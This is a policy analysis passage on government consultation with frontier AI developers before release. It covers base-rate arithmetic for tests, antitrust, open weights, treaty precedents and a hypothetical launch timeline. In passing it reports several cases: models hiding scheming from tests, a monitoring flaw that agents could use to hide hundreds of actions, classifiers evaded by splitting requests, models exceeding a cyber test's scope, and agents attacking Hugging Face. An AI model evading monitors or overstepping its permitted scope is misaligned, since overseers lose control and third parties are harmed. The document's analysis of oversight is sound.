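Anthropic has used a similar idea internally. Its original policy required stronger safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself without human help. In 2024 the company decided that the levels of ability it had first considered did not justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more evaluation and faster preparation. A consultation channel could treat precursors the same way, as a reason to ask what the developer will do if the next model goes further.

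The approach works only if models gain skills in the expected order, and they may not. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. A model could be good at a late step while testers are still looking for an early one. The earliest zones are also very broad. Many ordinary models can pursue a goal, so officials would learn almost nothing from a report that a new one can.

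In the last zone, the tests stop being reliable. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving fairly openly. It would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to hide them. For scheming, at least, developers need to report the middle steps, because by the final step their tests may find nothing.

### How many warnings would be false

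Suppose that developers release 60 models in a year and that 3 of them have a capability that matters. A test catches 80 percent of those 3 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 57. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any test for something rare. On average, the year looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
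| Does not have it | 5.7 | 51.3 | 57 |
| Total | 8.1 | 51.9 | 60 |

The test flags about 8 models, of which about 30 percent are real cases (2.4 divided by 8.1). Most of the warnings are false, even though the test correctly clears 90 percent of the harmless models, because harmless models outnumber the others by 19 to 1.

If every flag brought a 30-day freeze, developers of harmless models would lose about 170 days a year in total. They would have good reason to demand a test that flagged fewer models, which would probably miss more real cases. If a flag only opened a discussion that took two weeks of staff time, the false alarms would take up about 11 weeks of work a year.

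A channel without a freeze can therefore use a more sensitive test. Suppose a new version catches 95 percent of the real cases but wrongly flags 25 percent of the other models. It would flag about 17 models a year, and only about 17 percent of those flags would be correct. Officials would hold roughly twice as many discussions to catch about one more dangerous model every two years. The extra discussions could well be worthwhile if that model might help someone start a pandemic, provided the government has enough evaluators to examine each flag carefully.

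Officials can also use the discussion to separate real cases from false alarms. If they retested the original 8 models with an equally accurate test whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 77 percent of the models flagged twice would be real cases. In practice, both tests would probably misjudge some of the same models. The second test would also wrongly clear about one real case every two years, so a pass should not stop officials from asking further questions.

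Officials would need to keep the flags confidential and treat them as questions to investigate. If they published each flag as a finding of danger, about seven in ten would damage a developer whose model was harmless, and companies would soon become less willing to share results.

The original test would still miss about three dangerous models every five years. If a channel opened only after a positive result, those models would never come up, so a government also needs the right to raise a concern about a model that has passed its tests.

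## What changes when the developers are many private companies?

New START had two parties, and each controlled its own weapons. Frontier AI has a dozen or more developers in several countries. Nearly all are private companies, and no government can give orders to them all. A commission designed for two states would meet too rarely to keep up with the developers' releases. Any consultation channel would also have to protect each company's secrets from its rivals, and some companies could refuse to take part or publish model weights, which nobody can take back. Governments have faced parts of this problem before, with satellites, chemicals and genetically engineered crops.

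### Who builds the models, and who can bind them

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts the "notable" models of 2025 by country.

| Country | Notable models, 2025 | Main developers | Who can bind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta | The Commerce Department, through export controls; California, through SB 53 |
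| China | 30 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance | The internet regulator, through the launch filing |
| South Korea | 5 | LG AI Research | The Korean government, under an AI law in force since January 2026 |
| Britain, Canada, France, Hong Kong | 1 each | Various | Their own authorities, and in France the European Commission too |

Of the authorities in the table, only the Commission has much legal hold over companies based elsewhere.

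Not every notable model is a frontier model, because Epoch AI, which compiles the underlying list by hand, also includes models that are historically significant or often cited. The frontier is much more American than the list. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index of general capabilities since 2023 came from the United States, so the US government has had jurisdiction over the most capable model throughout that period. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

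*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that international governance can concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies, because hardly anyone else can afford a frontier training run. This depends on capability continuing to follow computing power, and there are some signs that it may not follow closely. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from a non-profit institute, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI reports comparable results on several benchmarks. Those results don't put OLMo at the frontier, but a government that kept in touch with only the ten largest companies could one day miss an important developer.

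### Five reviews at once

The American order invites developers to give officials up to 30 days with a model. According to Stanford HAI's website, there were 59 notable American models in 2025. If officials had been given the full 30 days with each one, about 4.8 of these periods would have been under way on an average day (59 × 30 ÷ 365).

The April edition of the same chapter gives 50 models rather than 59. Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list, including old ones, which probably explains the difference. With 50 models, the average falls to 4.1.

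Both figures probably overstate the normal workload, because the order covers only models above a cyber threshold and a company may offer less than 30 days. But releases come in bunches. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them. An agency staffed for the average workload would have been short of testers in the weeks before.

Twice-yearly sessions like those of New START's commission would be too infrequent to keep up with changes in the leading AI model. Seventeen models led Epoch AI's index in turn between February 2024 and June 2026, and both the median and the mean time in the lead were about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead changes three or four times in six months. Epoch AI counts a new leader even when its advantage is within the margin of error, so there were somewhat fewer clear changes.

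Diplomats who put the leading model on the agenda in January could therefore find in July that several others had overtaken it. They would need people who can call each other in any week. The formal sessions would be for slower questions, such as how to compare tests.

### Secrets between rivals

Unlike the parties to New START, a company that consults a government has to worry about competitors talking to the same officials. The officials' questions can reveal secrets, as questions between states can. If one developer tells American testers that its next model can take over an industrial control system, and the testers then ask a second developer about the same skill, the second developer can guess that a rival has achieved it.

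American law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. It is much harder to police officials' questions, which can reveal to one company what another has told them. Officials could ask every developer the same questions on the same schedule, so that no question points to the company that prompted it. But a general list gets vaguer answers than a question about one capability in one model, so protecting one company's secrets this way would mean learning less from the others.

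The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes developers voluntarily briefing an agency on a novel capability or on early findings from internal testing. It wants clearer protections for those who share information. These would benefit the Forum's members, but also any official who hopes to hear about a capability before the developer is sure of it.

### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that talks to an agency on its own has made no agreement with a rival. The risk begins when officials meet with several developers together, or when the developers share information with each other.

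The antitrust risk of sharing information then depends heavily on the subject. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But their statement doesn't necessarily cover talks about what a model can do or when it will launch, which are the subjects of a consultation before release.

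The question became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and said that the government would have to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that such an agreement could look like competitors restricting output, and that existing statutes give only partial protection. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports on a suit, filed by 21 September, claiming that the four companies coordinated a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers. Company lawyers will have noticed how quickly the suit was filed, though it doesn't show that there was any such agreement.

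Officials were mostly unsympathetic to an antitrust waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies asking for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The Justice Department's view was that the law already leaves room for safety work, and its antitrust head promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concrete concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist also saw no need for a waiver, and said that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

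A general assurance does not much help a lawyer decide whether to approve a particular phone call. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the same worry inside the labs. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether a coordinated rollout counts as ordinary safety cooperation.

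Consultation without a freeze has an advantage here. Mondaq advises companies to keep making their own decisions, and a developer that listens to a concern and then picks its own launch date follows that advice. If five developers all promised officials that they would delay release for a month, a plaintiff could more easily call it a pact. Developers would still be wise to keep launch dates out of any meeting that rivals attend.

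### Small firms and firms that refuse

Smaller companies suspect that the large ones will write the rules. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made this complaint about Amodei's waiver, and The Indian Express reports that other small competitors criticised it too. Their concern is reasonable even if everyone acts in good faith, because consultation has fixed costs. OpenAI could spread the cost of lawyers, secure connections and government liaison staff over 19 notable models in 2025, while a start-up would need much of the same for a single launch.

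Exempting small firms would spare them the cost of testing but could defeat the purpose, since a company with 50 employees can build a model that is very good at hacking. A better option is for the government to pay for the tests and name a contact whom any developer can call. By contrast, officials explained the present American framework only to the companies taking part.

A company may also decline to consult at all. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate article, that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report dangerous capabilities. Some companies may think silence is safer after seeing Anthropic consult the government about Fable 5 and lose it anyway.

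Private developers have less to fear from a consultation channel that cannot delay a launch, so more of them should join. For the same reason, the government has little leverage over those that don't. It could publish a list of participants so that customers can see who has joined. That might well persuade a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but it would have little effect on a laboratory that gives its models away.

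### Developers abroad and weights that nobody can recall

American officials have no authority to make Alibaba explain its next model, but the Chinese government does. It began using its influence during 2026. Lee and Hedlin report that it sent officials from the internet regulator and the state planning commission to Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

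In October China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. "World-leading" language models could also face limits on deployment overseas. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba then launched its latest flagship without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber skills. The companies apparently changed their releases in response to a ban that was only proposed, though they may have had other reasons. American companies had been restricting their own cyber models for months, and Alibaba can earn more from a model that customers cannot download.

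The Chinese government may not keep pushing in this direction. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both open source and "security and controllability", and concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

Outsiders have few tools once a developer has published a model's weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints. The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the White House framework did not cover open models as of August. Open models also do a lot of good. When OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, the platform used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend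 itself.

Z.ai's next model shows both the uses and the limits of consultation on open-weight models. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, the company carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The code for these fixes was public before the updated browser reached users, so an attacker could use the model to work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Raising this with Z.ai would achieve little now that the weights are out, but it is well worth raising with the makers of Firefox, who could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

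Consultation about closed models can give defenders more time. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, an interval AISI calls preparation time. An official who learns in January that a closed model has a new hacking skill can expect an open model to have it by about July or August.

The lag for general capabilities looks shorter. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six months if an open model must score strictly higher than the closed one to count as having caught up. The true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't release some of their best models. These figures may not hold for a particular skill, so defenders would be unwise to plan on having the full six months.

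Developers of open models could create more time for consultation by releasing in steps. Lee and Hedlin describe a framework from Z.ai and Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation, that sorts models into three zones. A green model is safe to publish in full. A yellow model can be offered only through the developer's own servers while testers study the weights. A red model stays unreleased until a review is complete, which is a self-imposed deployment freeze. The yellow zone suits consultation particularly well because customers can already use the model while officials raise concerns, and the developer has not yet published the weights, which would be irreversible.

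### Making states answer for companies in space

International law usually deals with states, so a treaty needs a way to reach private companies. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its nationals' activities in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities. The wording was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which in the early 1960s wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted companies to be allowed too.

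A similar article on AI would stop a government from dismissing a question about a model as a private matter. It would also push governments to find out what their developers were building. But the space treaty leaves each state to organise its own supervision. In the United States, one agency licenses launches, another handles radio frequencies and a third licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth. For years, no agency had clear authority over newer activities such as repairing satellites in orbit. AI companies would probably also invent things faster than legislators could decide which agency should supervise them.

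A regulator's refusal does not always stop a company. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission rejected an application from Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, to operate four satellites because it doubted that objects so small could be tracked reliably. Swarm launched them on an Indian rocket the next month anyway. The commission later obtained a $900,000 settlement, but the satellites stayed in orbit. If a developer posted a model's weights on a foreign website, its government would be in much the same position, able to penalize the developer but not to recall the weights.

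Requiring authorisation also gives the state a veto, but an AI agreement could leave out that requirement and keep the other two parts of Article VI. The state would be responsible for what its developers do and would supervise them closely enough to take that responsibility, but they could release new capabilities without its permission.

### Chemical companies and their national authorities

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a more practical arrangement. Each member state must set up a national authority to deal with other governments and with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The state must also pass laws that bind its own companies. Companies report to their government, which reports to the OPCW.

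Some inks contain thiodiglycol, which a chemist can also use to make mustard gas. If a manufacturer expects to use more than a tonne of it in a given year, its government must declare this at least 60 days before that year begins. If the manufacturer later adds to its plans, the government must declare the addition at least five days before the work starts. Sites that use more than ten tonnes are open to routine inspection. The OPCW carried out around 240 industry inspections a year before the pandemic.

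Under Article IX of the convention, other governments can also ask a state for clarification, and that state has ten days to supply enough information to answer. The article does not require a factory to stop work in the meantime. A consultation clause for AI would need something very close to this.

The deadline does not guarantee a good reply. In October 2021, 45 countries used Article IX to ask Russia about the poisoning of opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, mostly with questions of its own, and the 45 said it had not answered theirs. A government asked about an ink manufacturer would normally have much less to hide.

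The convention also protects business secrets. An annex sets rules for handling confidential information, and a site can shield sensitive equipment from inspectors if it finds another way to satisfy them. The chemical industry helped work out these rules and tried them in practice inspections before the treaty existed, which made them easier for companies to accept.

Chemicals are easier to list and weigh than an AI model's abilities, yet the convention's lists still fell behind. They did not include Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. The convention had always banned using such a substance as a weapon, listed or not, but routine declarations depended on the lists. Declarations about AI would likewise tend to cover capabilities that were already known, and the ten-day question would have to cover new ones.

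### The American crop consultations

The closest domestic precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) consultation process for foods from genetically engineered crops. In 1992 the FDA decided that these foods did not generally need its approval before sale, and invited developers to consult it instead. A company meets the agency's scientists early on, then submits a summary of its safety and nutrition data. The scientists check for new toxins or allergens and changes in nutrients, and may ask for more information. If they have no further questions, the FDA sends a letter recording the company's own conclusion that the food is safe. The letter is not an approval, and in it the FDA reminds the company that it remains responsible for the food.

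Participation has been high for a voluntary scheme. In 2001 the FDA believed that every such food on the American market had been through it, and by 2020 the agency had completed more than 150 consultations.

Companies had good reasons to take part in the consultation. The FDA can seize unsafe food, and an added substance that experts do not generally recognise as safe needs formal approval, so a company that skipped the talks risked tougher FDA action later. Grain buyers and food manufacturers also wanted to see the letter. In practice developers waited for it before selling, although the consultation did not require them to.

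The results appear good. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. This doesn't prove that the consultations kept dangerous foods off the market, since the companies may never have developed any.

Critics have focused on how little the FDA could require. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, examined 14 consultation files in 2003. It found that the FDA had asked for more data in six cases and that the companies had failed to supply it in three of them. In 2002, Congress's audit office reported that experts considered the tests adequate, but it recommended that the FDA check some of the companies' raw data at random instead of relying on summaries. Officials would have the same difficulty checking an AI developer's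 safety report if they could not run the model themselves.

The FDA also had doubts about leaving the scheme voluntary. In 2001 it proposed requiring companies to notify it at least 120 days before marketing a new food, because it expected the technology to spread and the products to become more complicated. It never finalized the rule, and developers kept consulting anyway.

Two differences make it risky to expect the same from AI. First, companies can take a problem food off the shelves, as they did in 2000 when StarLink, a maize permitted only as animal feed, turned up in taco shells. Even then, traces of it stayed in the grain supply for years. Second, crop developers typically spent a decade or more on a new variety, so waiting extra months for a letter was a relatively small delay. An AI developer that waited as long could easily lose its whole lead.

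## Can consultation help if it cannot stop a release?

Consultation can help without stopping a release if a warning reaches someone who can act on it in time. The best evidence is that developers have fixed safeguards after outside testers found weaknesses in them. There is far less evidence that a developer would drop a profitable feature because of concerns from officials who could only advise it.

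### Faults that testers found and developers fixed

Some of the government testing that led Anthropic to strengthen its classifiers happened before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the two agencies tested several versions of the classifiers, so they could check whether earlier fixes held.

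OpenAI had a similar experience with ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The fix may have come after the launch. If so, the case supports consultation without a freeze, because OpenAI quickly repaired a product that customers were already using.

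Officials sometimes know things that a company can't easily learn. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, helped Anthropic build a classifier that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear weapons work. Much of the knowledge needed to tell a dangerous question from a harmless one is secret, so Anthropic would have struggled to build the classifier alone. Anthropic has deployed it and says that early data suggest it works well (Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*).

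A more recent case concerns OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents rather than a launch. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into the company. The researchers found several flaws in the monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

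| Case | What outsiders contributed | What the developer changed | Who reported the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | CAISI and AISI attacked the classifiers before launch | Strengthened the classifiers | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI found two flaws | Fixed both, possibly after launch | OpenAI |
| Nuclear classifier | The NNSA supplied expertise | Added the classifier to Claude | Anthropic |
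| OpenAI's internal monitoring | METR and Redwood found ways round it | Patched its production safeguards | OpenAI; the evaluators had not verified the fixes |

The developers reported all these repairs themselves, and a company is more likely to publicise a fault it fixed than a warning it ignored. They also chose to give the testers access, so the cases are weak evidence of how a reluctant developer would behave. Every change was to a safeguard or a monitoring system, and none of the four accounts describes a developer making a model less capable or giving up a launch date.

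Private testers can produce useful criticism too. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities. It still criticised the product for relying heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, because an attacker who defeated the monitor might face no other defence. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that OpenAI redesigned whole parts of the product in response to outside testing. Governments therefore need to offer something more, such as secret knowledge or the ability to warn people outside the company.

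Testing also carries risk. On 3 August 2026, AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber test that began on 25 July. The test took place on controlled networks that imitated real ones. OpenAI has since called for better monitoring of such tests and clearer rules for stopping them. Those running a consultation channel would need both before requesting more tests.

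### Help that does not depend on the developer

Even if the developer does nothing, officials can pass a warning to the people who defend likely targets. The Semafor opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the American framework's real use is to give the government a head start, since nobody can certify a model as safe. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants a consistent testing process that gets advanced tools to trusted defenders quickly.

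This head start creates a conflict of interest for the NSA, which runs the American benchmarking and breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. If the agency learned that a model could attack some widely used software, it might want to exploit the weakness before anyone repaired it. A consultation rule could require officials to report the weakness to the software's maker within a fixed time.

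Officials may also discover that they were wrong, as the United States did about the Soviet control silos in the 1970s. Examples from AI are scarce because people rarely announce concerns that prove unfounded. But in the June suspension, Anthropic argued that much weaker models could find the same software flaws, and officials could have checked this claim before acting.

A written record makes a warning riskier to ignore. Suppose officials warn a developer in writing in June that its model can help people attack water utilities, and in August someone uses it to do so. The developer will have trouble persuading a court that it could not have foreseen the harm. That risk should make executives take the concern seriously, but it may also lead their lawyers to advise them to put as little as possible in writing.

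Under the current American scheme, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say who took part, CBS News reported. Sam Altman called the review of OpenAI's Astra model "productive", but customers cannot tell whether it led to any changes.

### OpenAI's proposal for a compulsory test

The most relevant proposal is OpenAI's call for compulsory testing, made on the day Trump signed the June order. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI would test each model and its safeguards, then recommend changes, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision and publish both CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

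CAISI could not block a release, but the proposal includes a short freeze, because a developer that needs an evaluation before release would have to wait until CAISI finishes or the deadline passes. OpenAI does not suggest how many days the evaluation should take. After the test, the developer would not have to wait for CAISI to agree with its response, so a dispute about the findings could not delay the launch.

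Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a critique of the proposal on 18 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* concludes that "mandatory" comes close to meaning "advisory". Khan compares CAISI's role to that of a well-funded red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure rule attached. She thinks that disclosure, together with liability for severe harm, is workable for most of what the proposal covers. This combination is weakest for catastrophes, because suing a company cannot undo a biological attack.

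Khan also criticises the deadline, because the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose CAISI can finish four evaluations a month. If developers submit seven models in one month and CAISI cannot catch up before the deadline, three are released without a completed evaluation. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could deliberately submit its model in a busy month.

She suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension. Such an extension would lengthen the freeze without creating a veto. A House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year, ten times what the centre receives now. Khan expects the main shortage to be of experts rather than computing power, since the industry can pay experts far more.

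Another problem is who designs the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on methods for measuring AI-driven AI research. Khan warns that whoever defines such a benchmark decides, in effect, what counts as dangerous. She would let companies contribute but require CAISI to publish its methods and keep the final say over them. She also questions OpenAI's plan for a network of certified private assessors, because the government could examine the only about five frontier laboratories itself. That might be quicker and would avoid relying on assessors whom the developers pay.

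The blogger thezvi, more impressed than other readers, wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the document "exceeds expectations a lot", but cautioned that the details of implementation matter.

The main bills in Congress differ from OpenAI's proposal, which is a company paper. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is closer to OpenAI's proposal on testing but goes further. It would give the NSA 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could generally release the model only if it followed the NSA's recommendations.

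Yet the same bill lets the developer proceed if the government misses its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer says the bill "isn't about stopping AI" (New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). That fairly describes its purpose, but the NSA could still stop a particular model.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Republicans hope to pass the summer's AI bill in the House before then. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but considers their scope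 and timing uncertain under a divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Better tests and a place to talk

The outside checks that the Federation of American Scientists recommends would improve the testing and leave the developer free to release. The research centres it proposes, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers' money. Federal agencies would still decide which models are covered.

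This is a good answer to Khan's concern about developers paying their assessors. It should also make it harder for a company to dismiss a result as one agency's mistake. But neither these checks nor published criteria for trusted partners would require a developer to respond to a concern.

Shaw and colleagues would start much earlier. Under what they call anticipatory arms control, laboratories, governments and weapons experts would agree on restraint before a technology is in military use or hard to restrict. In April 2026, more than 100 people met for this purpose at Pacific Grove, California, site of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. The organisers later published seven principles, one of which is that developers must help anticipate risks. Several leading AI companies and some governments have endorsed the process, and the organisers plan a second conference for April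 2027.

Shaw and his co-authors do not propose a procedure for giving notice of a particular model, testing it or replying to a concern. Conferences held a year apart could not deal with a launch six weeks away. But they could help people agree on which biological skills are worth raising as concerns, and introduce officials to the laboratory staff they may later need to call.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose AI arms control and emphasise how much AI could add to a state's power. A forum for discussing risks would not directly limit that power, so such critics should find it easier to accept than a treaty, although they might fear that the forum would lead to a treaty.

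| Proposal | What it would add | New duty for developers | Could it delay a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI evaluation and recommendations | Submit the model; publish findings and a response | Yes, until the test ends or the deadline passes | Company proposal |
| American AI Security Act | NSA evaluation | Submit the model; generally follow recommendations | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | Bill in House committees |
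| Federation of American Scientists | Outside assessors; published criteria for partners | None | Not by itself | Policy recommendations |
| Anticipatory arms control | Regular discussion of nuclear and biological risks | None that binds | No | Second conference planned |

### Would companies listen, and at what cost?

A developer can listen to officials' concerns and still launch on schedule. The repairs to classifiers probably cost much less than a missed launch would have, so they don't show that developers would accept a more expensive recommendation. Other pressures could help. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies refuse to use frontier models that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. Khan considers this one of the more enforceable parts of the company's plan, because the government controls its own purchases.

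That rule would give developers a reason to submit their models for testing, but not necessarily to act on the results, because a model could do badly in the evaluation and still qualify. Agencies would have to read the findings and take them into account when buying.

Developers also fear that evaluators working inside one company could take information to its rivals, according to Reuters. In the METR and Redwood pilot, the researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

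These precautions protected OpenAI but left the public record less complete. A company could address both concerns by giving a regulator the full text in confidence and publishing a shorter version. Khan recommends this for developers' transparency reports, so that the regulator can check whether the company has cut too much.

Many developers fear that advice will turn into an informal licence, and the June suspension gave them good reason. A narrow emergency power could reduce that fear if it replaced broader powers. Reuters reported in October on a draft bill that reflects Anthropic's proposals. The bill would let the government stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. No official could suspend a model alone, so the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge.

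Under such a law, an official with a lesser concern would have to persuade the developer. The developer could also speak more freely, because it would get a hearing before losing its product. But a hearing before a judge would offer little protection if the same department could still send an export control letter, so Congress would have to limit that power as well.

Supporters of stronger rules worry instead that consultation will replace those rules. OpenAI wants its federal framework to override state laws on the same risks. A draft House bill in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Khan warns that Congress could override laws such as California's SB 53 in a day, but CAISI would need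 years to develop the tests meant to replace them.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding substantive obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws remain in force, but there was no new bill text by 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast published *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Congress could also keep state laws in force until CAISI shows it can do the work, for instance by completing ten evaluations on time.

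So far, lawmakers have stayed interested in stronger measures despite the voluntary scheme. After the attack on Hugging Face, ten House members from both parties wrote that voluntary self-reporting was not enough, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. Representative Ted Lieu, one of the ten, wants the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order an AI system to shut down after a serious incident. The incidents probably influenced them more than the talks did, so their interest could fade in a year with few incidents.

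### Thirty days before a launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a hosted model on day 30, and the rules require it to give notice on day 1, supply the model for testing and answer any written concern within seven days. It may launch on schedule whatever happens.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer gives notice. It cannot rule out that the model can attack the control software that water utilities use. |
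| 2 | Testers get the launch version, with and without its safeguards. |
| 3–10 | Without safeguards, the model completes a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Its predecessor completed none. With safeguards, testers still succeed in 4 of 10 attempts by splitting the attack into harmless-looking requests. |
| 11 | Officials send the developer a written concern and warn the maker of the control software. |
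| 12–15 | Engineers from both sides discuss the results. The developer points out that the simulated utility ran outdated software. With current software, the model without safeguards succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts. |
| 16–25 | The developer trains a classifier that examines whole conversations instead of single requests. |
| 18 | The developer replies in writing. It accepts that splitting requests is a problem but disputes how dangerous the model is. |
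| 26–27 | Testers try splitting requests again, and succeed in 1 of 20 attempts. |
| 28 | Officials recommend that only verified customers run the model unattended for the first month. |
| 29 | The developer refuses in writing, because its rivals already offer unattended use to everyone. |
| 30 | The developer launches the model with this dispute open. |
| 60 | The two sides review how people have used the model. |

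By launch day, the developer has a better classifier, officials have a more accurate view of the danger, and the software's maker has had 19 days' warning. But if the first tests had taken four days longer and delayed the steps that followed, the second round would have ended on day 31, after the launch.

The day 60 review gives both sides a reason to be careful about what they write on days 28 and 29. If the logs show people using the unattended mode to attack utilities, the developer will find its refusal hard to defend, but it can still restrict that mode. If the logs show no such attacks, officials should consider dropping the recommendation, although some attackers may have escaped notice.

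Now suppose the developer gives notice on day 1 but refuses to supply the model. On day 11 officials raise a concern based on the notice alone. On day 18 the developer replies that it is satisfied with its own tests. The maker of the control software gets a warning that a new model might threaten its product, but no details of how.

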